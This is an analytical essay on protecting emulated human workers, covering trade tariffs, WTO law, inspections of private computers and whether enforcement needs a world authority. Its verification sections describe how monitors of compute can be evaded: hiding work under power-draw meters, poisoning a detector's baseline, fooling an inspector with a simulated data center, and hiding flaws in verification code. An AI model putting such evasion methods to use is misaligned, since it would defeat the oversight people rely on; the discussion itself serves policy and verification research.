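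In 1846 a new British government abandoned the separate duty rate for free-grown sugar. The Commons rejected an amendment against admitting more slave-grown sugar by 265 votes to 135. The duty on a hundredweight of ordinary foreign sugar fell from 63 shillings to 21, compared with 14 for colonial sugar, and the two rates became equal in 1854. Supporters of the change argued that people on the Continent would eat the slave-grown sugar whatever Britain did. Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition, insisted that working people would cheerfully pay an extra penny a pound to keep it out.

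Absell estimates that British consumers gained the equivalent of 31 to 43 percent of their earlier sugar consumption, more than half of it from Cuba and Brazil. The West Indies lost heavily, and the net effect on British income was close to zero. Slave imports into two of Brazil's main sugar provinces rose. Kaufmann and Pape report that by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the record, and they attribute this largely to the new duties. Absell is more cautious, noting that there is little direct evidence on sugar production in the slave economies.

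In the late 1840s Britain had about thirty ships off West Africa to stop the slave trade, while its shoppers helped to fund that trade by buying slave-grown sugar. In 1850 the patrols survived a vote to withdraw them. They cost the public a twentieth of 1 percent of national income, which few voters would have noticed, whereas everyone noticed the price of sugar. A tariff on services produced by emulated workers without the protections would come under the same pressure over prices. Under Hughes's cycles rule, it might have to keep legal advice, software and design almost 30 percent more expensive than abroad, for every customer and for as long as the rule lasted.

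### What world trade law allows

The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, generally forbids members to treat similar products differently because of where they come from. There is an old dispute over whether a shirt sewn by prisoners counts as similar to one sewn by free workers, but the treaty has exceptions for the products of prison labor and for measures necessary to protect public morals. The second exception is more promising for emulations.

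Rulings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have left room for rules about how a product is made. In 2001 its highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, upheld an American ban on shrimp caught with nets that drown sea turtles. It had rejected an earlier version because American officials demanded that other countries copy the US program. In 2014 it accepted that the EU could ban seal products because Europeans found the hunts cruel, though it faulted how the ban's exceptions worked. The seal case is a close parallel to emulations because it concerned the suffering of nonhuman beings abroad. A government that banned goods made by unprotected emulations would have to show that its public really cares about them, which would be hard if most people shared Caplan's view that they feel nothing. It would also have to hold its own firms to the same rule.

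A border charge is harder to justify. WTO members may charge imports the equivalent of a domestic tax on similar goods, but a minimum standard of leisure is a regulation, not a tax. A government could strengthen its case by writing the protection as a tax, such as a levy on every subjective hour of work that pays into a retirement fund. It could then charge the same levy on the hours worked to make imported goods. Russia opened a WTO dispute over the EU's carbon border levy in 2025, even though the EU designed the levy to mirror the price its own producers pay for permits.

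Services fall under a separate agreement, which also has an exception for public morals. Antigua used that agreement to challenge American bans on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the bans protected public morals, but ruled against the United States because it had not shown that the bans applied equally to American firms taking bets on horse races. A ban on work from unprotected emulations could fail for the same reason if it exempted a local industry.

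From 1998, WTO members also repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, most recently in 2024 for a period ending by March 2026. Many bilateral agreements contain a permanent version of this promise. A tax that applies to local and foreign work alike would not break these promises.

Trade law would probably delay such measures less than politics would. The Appellate Body has had no quorum since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. Disputes also take years, and the age of emulations might be over before the first decision.

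### Proving who did the work

American customs officers expect importers to trace a product back to its raw materials, and laboratories can help by matching cotton fibers to the soil and water where the plant grew. Programs and contracts carry no such physical traces. If two copies of the same lawyer work in different jurisdictions and only one gets rest, their contracts may be indistinguishable. The work also arrives through an encrypted connection, and advice is consumed as soon as the client hears it. The EU ban may not cover such work anyway, because its guidelines define products as things that people manufacture, grow or extract, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation*.

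Proof would have to come from where the work was done. A data center under inspection could attach a digitally signed record to each piece of work, stating how many subjective hours it took and what protections the workers had. Officials would presume that work without a signed record came from unprotected workers, as under the Uyghur Act. This would work only if someone could inspect the data center.

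A signature shows that an inspected center released a file, but not that its workers wrote it. The center could buy a draft from unprotected spurs abroad, have one rested lawyer read it, and sign. Officials could catch crude versions of this by comparing output with capacity. A center with room for 10,000 emulations at human speed has 240,000 subjective hours a day, or 168,000 working hours under the cycles rule, so it can't honestly sign for half a million hours of work a day. It's harder to detect a center that declares one hour for a contract that took ten to write. The declared hours would have to include the work on every draft, library and design that went into the product, and each of these would need its own signature. Much software today includes code from strangers all over the world, so this would greatly change how people write it.

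A jurisdiction can regulate buyers more easily than it can stop files at the border. The EU already taxes digital services that cross its borders without passing through customs. Foreign sellers must register and charge value-added tax to consumers, while businesses report the services they buy abroad and pay the tax themselves. A protective jurisdiction could make businesses keep signatures as they keep invoices, and charge them the default rate on any purchase without a signature. It could also enforce its rules through banks. In 2006 Congress made it illegal for online gambling firms to accept most payments from Americans, and told banks to block them. PartyGaming, a leading poker site, left the American market at once and lost more than half of its stock market value in a day.

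Both methods work on large, visible firms, but a business could escape them by buying unprotected work through a foreign affiliate or paying in a form that banks don't see. Firms would have more reason to do this as the protection got more expensive, and avoiding a cycles rule would save enough money to fund elaborate evasion.

### How large the protected market must be

If a rule covers only work sold in the protected market, a foreign firm that already has enough protected workers can comply without improving anyone's conditions, by reassigning those workers to customers in that market. Louisiana could have redirected its sugar in much the same way.

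A stricter rule would let a firm sell in the protected market only if it protected all of its workers everywhere. Whether the firm agrees depends on how much of its business is there. Let s be that share, m the firm's profit as a share of its costs, and x the share by which the protection raises those costs. Suppose prices in the protected market rise enough to cover x, and prices elsewhere don't. By complying, the firm keeps its profit on protected sales but loses x on the rest. By leaving, it loses the protected sales. It complies if sm is at least (1 − s)x, which means

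s ≥ x / (x + m)

When x is greater than m, a firm that complied would lose money on its sales elsewhere. It must therefore choose between the two markets, and it complies only if the protected market is at least half of its business.

| Rise in total costs (x) | Share needed if profit is 2% of costs | Share needed if profit is 10% | Share needed if profit is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 percent (the cycles rule) | 50% | 50% | 49% |
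| 10 percent | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 percent | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.1 percent | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |

The United States and the EU together produce a little over two-fifths of world output, so even acting jointly they could not impose the cycles rule on a firm whose sales were spread evenly around the world. Either one alone could impose a protection that raises costs by a tenth of a percent, such as a fund that retires one-hour spurs at a millionth of human speed. Whether they could impose protections between these two depends on the firm's profits, which competition among emulations would tend to keep low.

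The protected market would also shrink as a share of the world economy, because a border rule doesn't stop refusers from growing faster. If the protected market started at 90 percent of the world economy and the refusers' economies doubled every month, its share would fall below half in less than eleven months under protections that slow growth by 30 percent. Under protections that slow growth by 1 percent, that would take about 26 years.

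## How could anyone verify how emulations are treated on private computers?

A signed record from a data center is of little use unless somebody can check what goes on inside. The protections a government imposes at home also depend on such checks, because an owner can claim to comply while secretly running workers who get none of them. John Smith, the businessman in the debate between Hanson and Hughes, faces hardware costs of $1 a year per emulation and a legal wage of $100. He can pay 10,000 workers $1,000,000 a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself, who are unlikely to complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them.

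This temptation is why Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages more than tenfold. The further a rule pushes wages above the market level, the more draconian the monitoring must become. Hughes replied that many employers evade today's labor laws too, for example by paying in cash, and that the remedy is a more capable state. He expected technology to make enforcement cheaper, and gave speeding as an example. He drove over the limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching most speeders would take about ten times as many traffic police. Trackers in cars could catch them automatically.

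A simple model shows what the two men were disagreeing about. Suppose hardware for one copy costs h a year, inspectors have a chance p of finding a hidden copy in any given year, and a court can make the owner pay at most M for each one they find. Cheating saves the owner the difference between the legal wage w and h, so obeying the law is the better bet as long as

w ≤ h + pM

If h is $1 and M is $100, a 9 percent chance of discovery makes the highest enforceable legal wage $10, which is Hanson's ceiling. A 1 percent chance lowers it to $2, and a 50 percent chance raises it to $51. Hughes was counting on inspectors getting better at finding cheats, which would raise the ceiling. Inspectors would also have to find them quickly. If money doubles every month, a cheat who escapes notice for a year has turned each dollar he saved on the first day into about $4,000, so a fine that seemed severe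 when the legislature set it would hardly hurt him.

Hanson saw two ways to catch Smith. Officials could inspect every computer able to run an emulation nearly as efficiently as a purpose-built machine, or they could estimate how many people it must take to produce what he sells. Inspectors would have fewer computers to watch if a protection added little to the cost of labor. Hughes's cycles rule adds 43 percent to the cost of an hour's work, so nobody would evade it on a machine that costs three times as much to run per emulation, and inspectors could ignore such machines. To enforce a wage of 100 times the hardware cost, they would have to watch machines up to 100 times less efficient than the best.

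### What an inspector has to find out

Nobody has designed inspections for emulations, but researchers have studied how countries could check one another's compliance with agreements to limit AI, and many of their tools would also work for emulations. An inspector of emulated work would need to establish five things, which the table lists from easiest to hardest.

| What the inspector must establish | Main evidence | State of the methods in late 2026 |
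|---|---|---|
| A machine exists | Chip sales, satellite images, power use | Works for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| It runs an emulation | Electrical measurements | Laboratory tests on AI chips |
| How many emulations it runs, and how fast | Electrical measurements, reruns of declared work, output | Laboratory tests, but no mutually trusted place to do the reruns |
| Whether any copy was deleted | A register of copies, tamper-evident hardware | Nobody has built it |
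| How the workers fare | Interviews, inspectors with full access | Interviews could start at once |

### Finding the machines

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since no reply can travel faster than light. This works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

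Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. An emulation economy would shrink this problem quickly. If hardware doubled every month and every new chip were registered, the unregistered chips would make up less than 2 percent of the total after six months.

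Satellite images reliably reveal only large data centers, those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. A determined owner could also build underground and disguise the work as mining. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data center on the seabed is feasible only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would probably detect its construction.

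The amount of hardware a cheat would have to hide depends on how much computing power an emulation needs, and estimates differ enormously. Sotala, citing a 2008 technical study, gives a likely range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for an emulation running at human speed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15 for a system that matches the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, but copying a particular person may take much more. An H100 GPU performs about 10^15 operations a second.

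| Operations a second per emulation | H100 chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^22 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts |
| 10^25 | 10 billion | 10 terawatts |

Running one person would take half of the world's AI chips by the third row's figure, and about 500 times as many chips as exist by the last row's. Even the second row's figure is probably too low, because it counts only arithmetic. If the emulation had to store eight bytes for each of a quadrillion connections between neurons, that data alone would fill the memory of 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

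Nobody could hide an emulated workforce on today's chips, and nobody would want to run one, since renting 1,000 H100s costs tens of thousands of dollars a day. Evasion becomes a problem only when hardware is cheap enough for emulations to compete for jobs, and by then the workforce is much easier to conceal. Hanson expects about half of an emulation's hardware cost to go on energy and cooling, so if electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, we can estimate a hidden workforce's power draw from the price of an emulation.

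| Hardware cost per emulation | Power for one | Power for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 a day | 2.1 kilowatts | 21 megawatts |
| $1 a day | 210 watts | 2.1 megawatts |
| $1 a year | 0.6 watts | 5.7 kilowatts |

If each of John Smith's 10,000 illegal copies cost $10 a day to run, satellites would probably spot his data center. At $1 a day, it would look like a hospital or a large hotel from above. At the price in Hanson's example, the copies would use about as much electricity as five American homes.

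The biggest difference between verifying the treatment of emulations and verifying AI agreements is the scale of computing involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, as training a leading AI model requires, so it can leave small users alone. Checks on the treatment of emulations would have to cover small users too, because an owner can enslave one emulation on one small machine.

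Cheats might also run emulations on hijacked computers. Sotala estimated that a network of hijacked home computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, could run 12,000 copies of a digital mind that needed only 10^13 operations a second. If an emulation needed 10^18, the same network could run only one, at about an eighth of human speed. The danger is remote unless emulations turn out to need very little computing power.

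### Reading the power supply

The electric current a machine draws gives some indication of what it is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current, to test whether it could reveal an owner secretly training an AI model on a chip declared for other work. Earlier detectors were trained on examples of forbidden work, and their success rate fell below half on some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of declared work, so that it flagged anything different. It detected at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which training ran, under each of five disguises, and it detected bursts of training hidden among declared work after a median of three seconds.

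An inspector could use the same method to find emulations on machines whose owners say they have none. But Kimpson's chip had only three kinds of declared work, whereas a commercial data center runs programs for thousands of customers. Each new program could set off an alarm. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

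The baseline recording of normal work is another weak point, because the owner may be running hidden work while the inspectors record. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training, and nothing alerted the inspectors. John Smith could run his secret copies on the day of the recording, and the detector might then treat them as normal.

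Measuring how much work a machine does is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy a machine uses over some period:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

An inspector's meter shows only the total energy used by declared operations, hidden operations and overhead such as cooling. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and where the data are stored, so an owner can do the declared work more efficiently and use the energy saved for hidden work.

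On Nvidia's A100 chips, one such schedule hid work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity. In the worst case, inspectors using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of capacity, because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed, and the owner accepts the tightest restrictions the paper considers, this figure falls to 5.9 percent.

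A margin of 5.9 percent would be good enough to enforce a wage. On a site with room for 10,000 emulations, 590 could be hidden. At Hanson's prices, an owner who hid that many and paid everyone else the legal wage would cut his wage bill by a little under 6 percent. But the margin is a poor safeguard against cruelty, since those 590 people could be suffering without any meter detecting them.

The measurements also can't distinguish ten emulations running at 1,000 times human speed from 10,000 running at human speed, because both need about the same computing. This matters little if the law defines protections per subjective hour. A bigger problem is that the emulator probably does much the same arithmetic whether the worker is reviewing a contract, resting or in pain.

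### Checking the declared work

An inspector could check what happened in a particular hour by rerunning the emulation, if the owner had kept the worker's saved state from the start of the hour and a record of every outside input she received. The same software, run from the same state with the same inputs, should end in the same final state. If it doesn't, the record is false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a group of machines, which would make such records harder to forge.

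Inspectors would need to rerun surprisingly few hours. If a share f of the declared hours are false and the inspector reruns n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an owner falsifies the records for 1 percent of the hours its emulations live through, rerunning 300 randomly chosen hours has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the site. A site running 10,000 emulations at human speed produces 240,000 subjective hours a day, so rerunning 300 of them would take 0.125 percent of its daily capacity.

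Rerunning an hour of an emulation, unlike rerunning AI training, creates another hour of somebody's life. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If that is right, an inspector who reran an hour of torture would torture the worker again. Usually this wouldn't happen, because a guilty owner would declare something harmless. If he declared that the worker spent the hour in a virtual garden, the inspector would rerun an hour in the garden and find that the final state didn't match. Ending the rerun does the worker little harm if the record is true, because the original carried on from exactly the same state. If the record is false, the worker in the rerun has lived an hour that nobody else remembers, so the inspector would have to save her final state.

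The practical obstacle is where to do the verification. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that all parties trust "a tall order" even for AI models. The stakes are higher for emulations because the saved state is the worker, and anyone who steals it can put her to work or torture her. Even an honest firm would have good reason to keep its files out of a government building that holds copies of every firm's best workers.

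Hanson's other route, estimating headcount from output, requires no access to the firm's computers. Suppose reviewing a contract usually takes an hour, and a firm declares 1,000 emulated lawyers working twelve hours a day at human speed. They can review 12,000 contracts a day. If the firm sells 100,000 reviews a day, it would need to explain the difference. Talent isn't a plausible explanation, because Hanson estimates that the best clan at any task is only about 3 percent ahead of the second best. But better software could plausibly explain it, as could ordinary AI that drafts most of the text. Output figures are therefore more useful for choosing whom to inspect than for proving a violation.

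### Deleted copies

An owner can delete a worker and leave no evidence for an inspector. The law could require owners to register every copy when they make it, store its final state, and submit a short fingerprint of that file to the register. An inspector could then pick registered copies at random and ask to see their stored files. The owner could not substitute another file, because its fingerprint would not match.

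This does nothing for copies he never registered. To find those, an inspector could compare the hours that the hardware produced with the hours that the stored and running workers lived through. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of logs and billing records to work out how much computing a cloud customer has used. Dividing the result by what an emulation needs gives subjective hours:

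H = (s × u × t × n) / (3,600 × o)

Inspectors could estimate how much subjective time a site ran by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed in use, and the seconds they ran, then dividing by the operations an emulation needs for one subjective second. Suppose a site's logs add up to 24,000 subjective hours in a day, but its files contain only 22,000 hours of new memories. Either the machines did some other work, or emulations lived through 2,000 hours that no surviving file records. The same test would catch an owner who mistreats a worker and then restores her from a file saved beforehand, so that she has nothing to report.

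Customers could split their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share records. The owner of a private machine writes his own logs, so verification there needs hardware that he can't alter without leaving a trace. Scher and Thiergart describe one design, a secure processor that sits next to each chip, checks what the chip does and can save snapshots of its memory. If the processor detects tampering, its enclosure destroys the chip. They think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Both features would need changing for emulations, because a snapshot would contain part of a person and destroying the chip might kill whoever was running on it.

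### Asking the workers

An inspector can interview emulated workers about their treatment, while someone inspecting AI hardware has to infer what a chip has been doing. Interviewing a worker for one subjective hour per subjective year would take about 0.01 percent of the worker's time, plus an hour of the inspector's. For spurs that last only an hour, the inspector would have to interview a sample, because interviewing all of them would take as long as the work.

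Archived copies of emulations would help, because a spur that worked years ago could wake for a few minutes and testify. An abusive owner would want to destroy these copies, so a law could treat a missing file as evidence against the owner.

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that their value depends on how many accomplices the owner has and how loyal they are. John Smith's 10,000 accomplices are all copies of himself, so they are probably loyal. Other owners could choose docile people to copy, or coach the copies before interviews. They could also substitute a well-treated copy for the one the inspector asked to see, unless the register has a fingerprint to check. A worker's complaint is therefore much more useful evidence than her statement that everything is fine.

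### Inspectors that forget

Finding out more than workers will tell would require someone to inspect the computer itself, which would expose trade secrets, private conversations and the workers themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the search. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. Hanson describes police spurs that study private information and report only violations. He also describes a "safe" to which two emulations each send a spur. The spurs can show each other anything inside, but the safe releases only a single yes or no.

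An employer and a labor inspector could use a safe, a sealed computer that releases only a short answer. Each would put in a spur, a short-lived copy of themselves. The employer's spur would open the records, the inspector's spur would read them, and the answer would be "lawful" or "unlawful". A thousand searches would leak at most a thousand yes-or-no answers, far too little information to steal a copy of an emulated mind.

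This method has two problems. An inspector that has forgotten everything can't defend its finding in court, so a firm accused of cruelty could not cross-examine the only witness. The method also relies on short-lived copies, which a limit on deletion would restrict. If the law forbids destroying any copy without saving its final state, somebody has to store the inspector, along with the secrets it was supposed to forget. One solution to both problems is to encrypt the stored inspector and split the key between the firm and a court, so that neither could wake it alone. Where the law allows a copy to lose a few hours of memory, the inspector could instead return to its state before the search. Using an ordinary AI system as the inspector might avoid the deletion problem, if the law didn't protect such systems from deletion.

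A more serious problem is that an emulated inspector sees only what its computer shows it. Hanson expects emulations to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, to test their loyalty. If the inspector runs on the owner's machine, the owner could show it a virtual data center full of contented workers. The inspector therefore has to run on hardware that the inspectorate controls, with a connection to the owner's chips that the owner can't alter, which again requires tamper-evident hardware.

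Shulman extended the idea to countries that don't trust each other. Each government would contribute copies of people it trusts to joint teams, which would travel inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Members could check the program's incoming signals together, and each would have its own way to alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and short to prevent codes. The teams would be reset regularly to their saved states, so a country could admit them without fear that they would carry its military secrets home.

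The same arrangement might work within one country, with one inspector from the employer's clan, one from the workers' and one from the state. Its main advantage is that only one of the inspectors has to be honest. But all of them must accept losing their memories of each search. Shulman was writing about superorganisms, whose members accept this by definition. Other emulations might accept losing a few hours of memories, but perhaps not those of a long posting.

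### Privacy and oppression

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They compare this with the services that protect children from abuse at home. But a social worker can inspect a home without reading the family's thoughts, whereas an emulation's computer is its home, body and memory. Searching that computer therefore takes the most privacy from the emulations the search is meant to protect.

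Hughes accepted that enforcement in a democracy is limited by what people will pay and how much intrusion on their liberty and privacy they will tolerate. He thought cheaper technology would ease the first limit and force an open decision about how much intrusion to accept. He suspected that if Connecticut could catch every speeder, voters might raise the speed limit to the 80 miles an hour people were already driving. Similarly, voters who would support a minimum wage of $100 if they assumed many employers would ignore it might prefer $10 if inspectors would search every computer.

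He also granted that democracies can destroy liberties and waste huge sums on law enforcement. Shulman describes a starker danger, in which a ruler could copy one loyal officer enough times to assign a monitor to every resident, and could replace each monitor with a fresh copy before its opinions changed. He writes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution, enforce limits on copying, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. A government with this force would not depend, as governments usually have, on police and soldiers who might refuse orders.

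Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Checks on emulated workers can't be limited to large-scale computing, because small machines can hold them. A legislature could instead require officials to begin with evidence that reveals nothing about anyone's mind, such as chip registers, power use and sales. They could ask a judge to authorize an inspector only if those records were inconsistent, and the inspector's public code would list the few questions it may answer. Some small-scale cruelty would go unnoticed under this rule, but most emulations would never have their memories searched. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common such cruelty would be, which Hanson and Caplan disagree about.

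The judges would need to be emulations too, because emulated inspectors running at 1,000 times human speed could carry out a century's worth of searches in five weeks, before a human court had heard the first appeal.

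## Does protection require a world authority?

Inspectors can search only the computers that their own government can reach. Hanson imagined John Smith secretly running 10,000 copies of himself, and said that catching Smith would not be enough because employers could still operate openly from "free wage zones", places with no legal minimum wage. He said that preventing such zones would take global governance. Hughes agreed, and this is one of the few points they settled.

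But they were discussing a legal wage of 100 times the hardware cost, and avoiding it would save so much that even a tiny free wage zone would attract every firm that could move. Few firms would move to avoid a rule that added a tenth of a percent to their costs, so the agreement doesn't show that every protection needs a world government. In his closing remarks, Hughes recommended a more general argument by Nick Bostrom, which would cover cheap protections too.

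### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that competition might remove whatever makes life worth living, and he imagines two ways this could happen to emulations. In one, they outsource their arithmetic, their language and eventually their decisions to specialized modules, until no conscious mind is left. In the other, they stay conscious but do nothing except work. Hughes's rule reserving 30 percent of each worker's computing time is meant to prevent the second.

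The argument starts from the claim that things people value may cost more than they earn. Humans joke, dance and play partly because these displays helped their ancestors attract mates and allies, much as a peacock's tail attracts mates. An employer who can inspect a mind directly doesn't need such displays. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for assuming that leisure won't be a handicap.

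If leisure is a handicap, minds that give it up will outcompete minds that keep it. The leisured minds might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward nothing. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because of the good lives that the lost resources could have supported.

Nobody could stop workaholic minds from appearing either. Software can prevent copying errors, but people also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up their free time. The remaining option is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the stripped-down minds and subsidizing the others. Bostrom argues that private generosity would not be enough, because the more productive minds might rob the others, values drift, and a million people who all want leisured minds to survive can each leave the others to pay.

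The last premise is that no local power can do this for long. A country that taxes its most productive minds grows more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection resumes among countries. Governments that expect this may abandon their protections early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep control.

This last premise is much stronger for protections that slow growth a lot than for those that slow it a little. Growth can't go on forever, so a small handicap need not become fatal, as it would in an endless race. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, or 266 doublings from a single atom. If every atom could somehow become a computer and a protection slowed growth by 1 percent, a rival without it would be only about six times as large when the atoms ran out. If the protection slowed growth by 30 percent, the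 rival would be about 10^24 times as large.

Bostrom could reply that competition continues after growth stops, because the more productive side can buy or seize what the other side owns. That is true, but his case then depends on how secure property rights are. If they are secure, a protection that reduces productivity only slightly could last without a singleton.

### What a singleton could be

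*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and that controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and who owns which land. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of the leading powers could meet both requirements. A treaty system would qualify if its members could stop anyone from growing powerful outside it.

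The least familiar form is a self-enforcing moral code. It would require firms to treat their emulated workers decently and to give better terms to other firms that follow the code. Once enough firms did both, the rest would join out of self-interest. For a protection as expensive as the cycles rule, firms following the code might first have to account for half of a typical firm's business. The code would also depend on reliable ways to check who was following it.

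A singleton could leave most of life unregulated and contain many societies with different laws, which makes the idea less alarming than a world state. Hughes still doubted that many people would be enthusiastic about it. He thought most would not want to live under a despot or a superintelligent AI, and would not trust a universal moral code to deter people from breaking it.

During the debate Hughes also considered a proposal from Russell Wallace, another participant, for a very powerful AI that would keep separate regions for emulations and biological humans from interfering with each other. He objected that such an AI would itself be a world ruler, and that if people could control and replace it, it would be part of a global democracy. Borders that nobody can cross would also be a problem for emulated workers, because they would protect employers in a cruel region as well as protecting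 a region with strict protections from conquest.

Bostrom thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Human organization has grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe might speed up this growth. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi accepts that organization has grown in scale but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend toward larger units is weak evidence that one will eventually cover the world, because only that last step removes every rival.

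### How emulations might build one

Shulman thinks emulations might be able to build a singleton, a single world authority, more easily than humans could. A superorganism, a group of emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, could staff an entire civil service and army with copies of one trusted person. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could police a treaty with joint inspection teams, and others could join until the treaty covered the world.

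Clans would want an agreement to escape competition. In a Malthusian economy, a clan that falls slightly behind may no longer be able to pay for its hardware. If somebody discovers a change to the emulation software that makes workers more productive but more likely to go insane, Shulman expects competition to push every clan toward adopting it. All of them could therefore gain from an agreement not to adopt it.

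An order built this way would reflect its founders' values. A group of superorganisms might ban alterations that cause insanity but see nothing wrong with deleting workers by the billion. Shulman worries that competition could produce "quite inhuman values" before any agreement is in place, and he recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations carefully so that human values have more influence on what follows. How well such an order protected workers might depend more on whom the first firms scanned than on the text of any treaty.

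Bostrom and Shulman describe another tool, the treaty bot, which is an artificial mind that the parties to an agreement build to enforce it. A treaty bot could judge matters that are hard to define in a contract, such as whether an hour an employer records as leisure was really free time. For many purposes it would need to be at least as capable as a human.

The difficulty is building a bot that both sides trust. They could build it together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can design a good enough one. Bostrom and Shulman offer no solution if neither method works.

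Assadi gives an example of how easy it is to hide a flaw in software. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmless-looking code that misbehaves, asked for a program to verify nuclear disarmament by comparing a measurement of a warhead with a trusted reference and reporting only "yes" or "no". The winning entry could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A treaty bot that reports only whether a data center is lawful would have the same weakness, and its approval might persuade other inspectors to stop looking.

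Bostrom and Shulman also expect such technology to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. A bot could alert a government that its neighbor had broken the rules on leisure. It would be less useful for persuading the neighbor to accept the rules, particularly if most voters there agreed with Caplan that emulations feel nothing. The same technology could also help a cartel of employers hold together and lobby against protection.

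### The deadline set by space

A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies within its reach, so Shulman thinks emulations would have to establish a singleton before they dispersed into space. Colonists outside the agreement could refuse to adopt its protections for workers, and they would have room to grow. Nearly all the resources in the solar system lie beyond Earth, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to them could soon far outgrow one without it.

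The deadline could come quickly. Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use. An emulation economy that started at today's level of energy use and doubled its consumption every month would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen months. Computing will probably become more efficient, which would delay that date, but firms would start looking beyond Earth well before they ran out of energy.

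Fast emulations would find distant colonies hard to govern. A signal to Mars can take 22 minutes, which an official running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as about fifteen days. A signal to the nearest star takes more than four years, which she would experience as over 4,000 years.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could either postpone distant settlement until it can control the settlements, or send only colonists who deeply want to obey its basic laws and who will pass that desire on to their descendants. Emulations would suit the second plan fairly well, because a ship could carry a paused copy of a loyal official, whose values could not change during the voyage. But her values could change after she arrived and began copying herself, and nobody on Earth would find out for years.

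Shulman expects that if no singleton formed in time, competing colonists would use almost all the resources they reached to travel faster, leaving very little for lives worth living. Hanson has called this pattern burning the cosmic commons.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom concedes that a world authority might become a permanent, global oppressive regime. When a single country is badly governed, other countries can overtake it, accept its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. If a world authority governed badly, there would be no outside country to do these things.

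Caplan (Econlib, 2005) identified two main dangers: any technology that solves a dictatorship's problem of succession, and political movement toward world government. He argued that totalitarian states now have to expose their future leaders to demoralizing foreign influences or fall behind their rivals. In a passage from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more.

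That figure is guesswork, and it doesn't reflect the ways emulation makes the danger worse. An emulated dictator would need no successor, because he would not age and loyal officials could restore him from an archive if his values drifted. Subjects running at 1,000 times human speed would also live through a thousand years of tyranny in a single calendar year.

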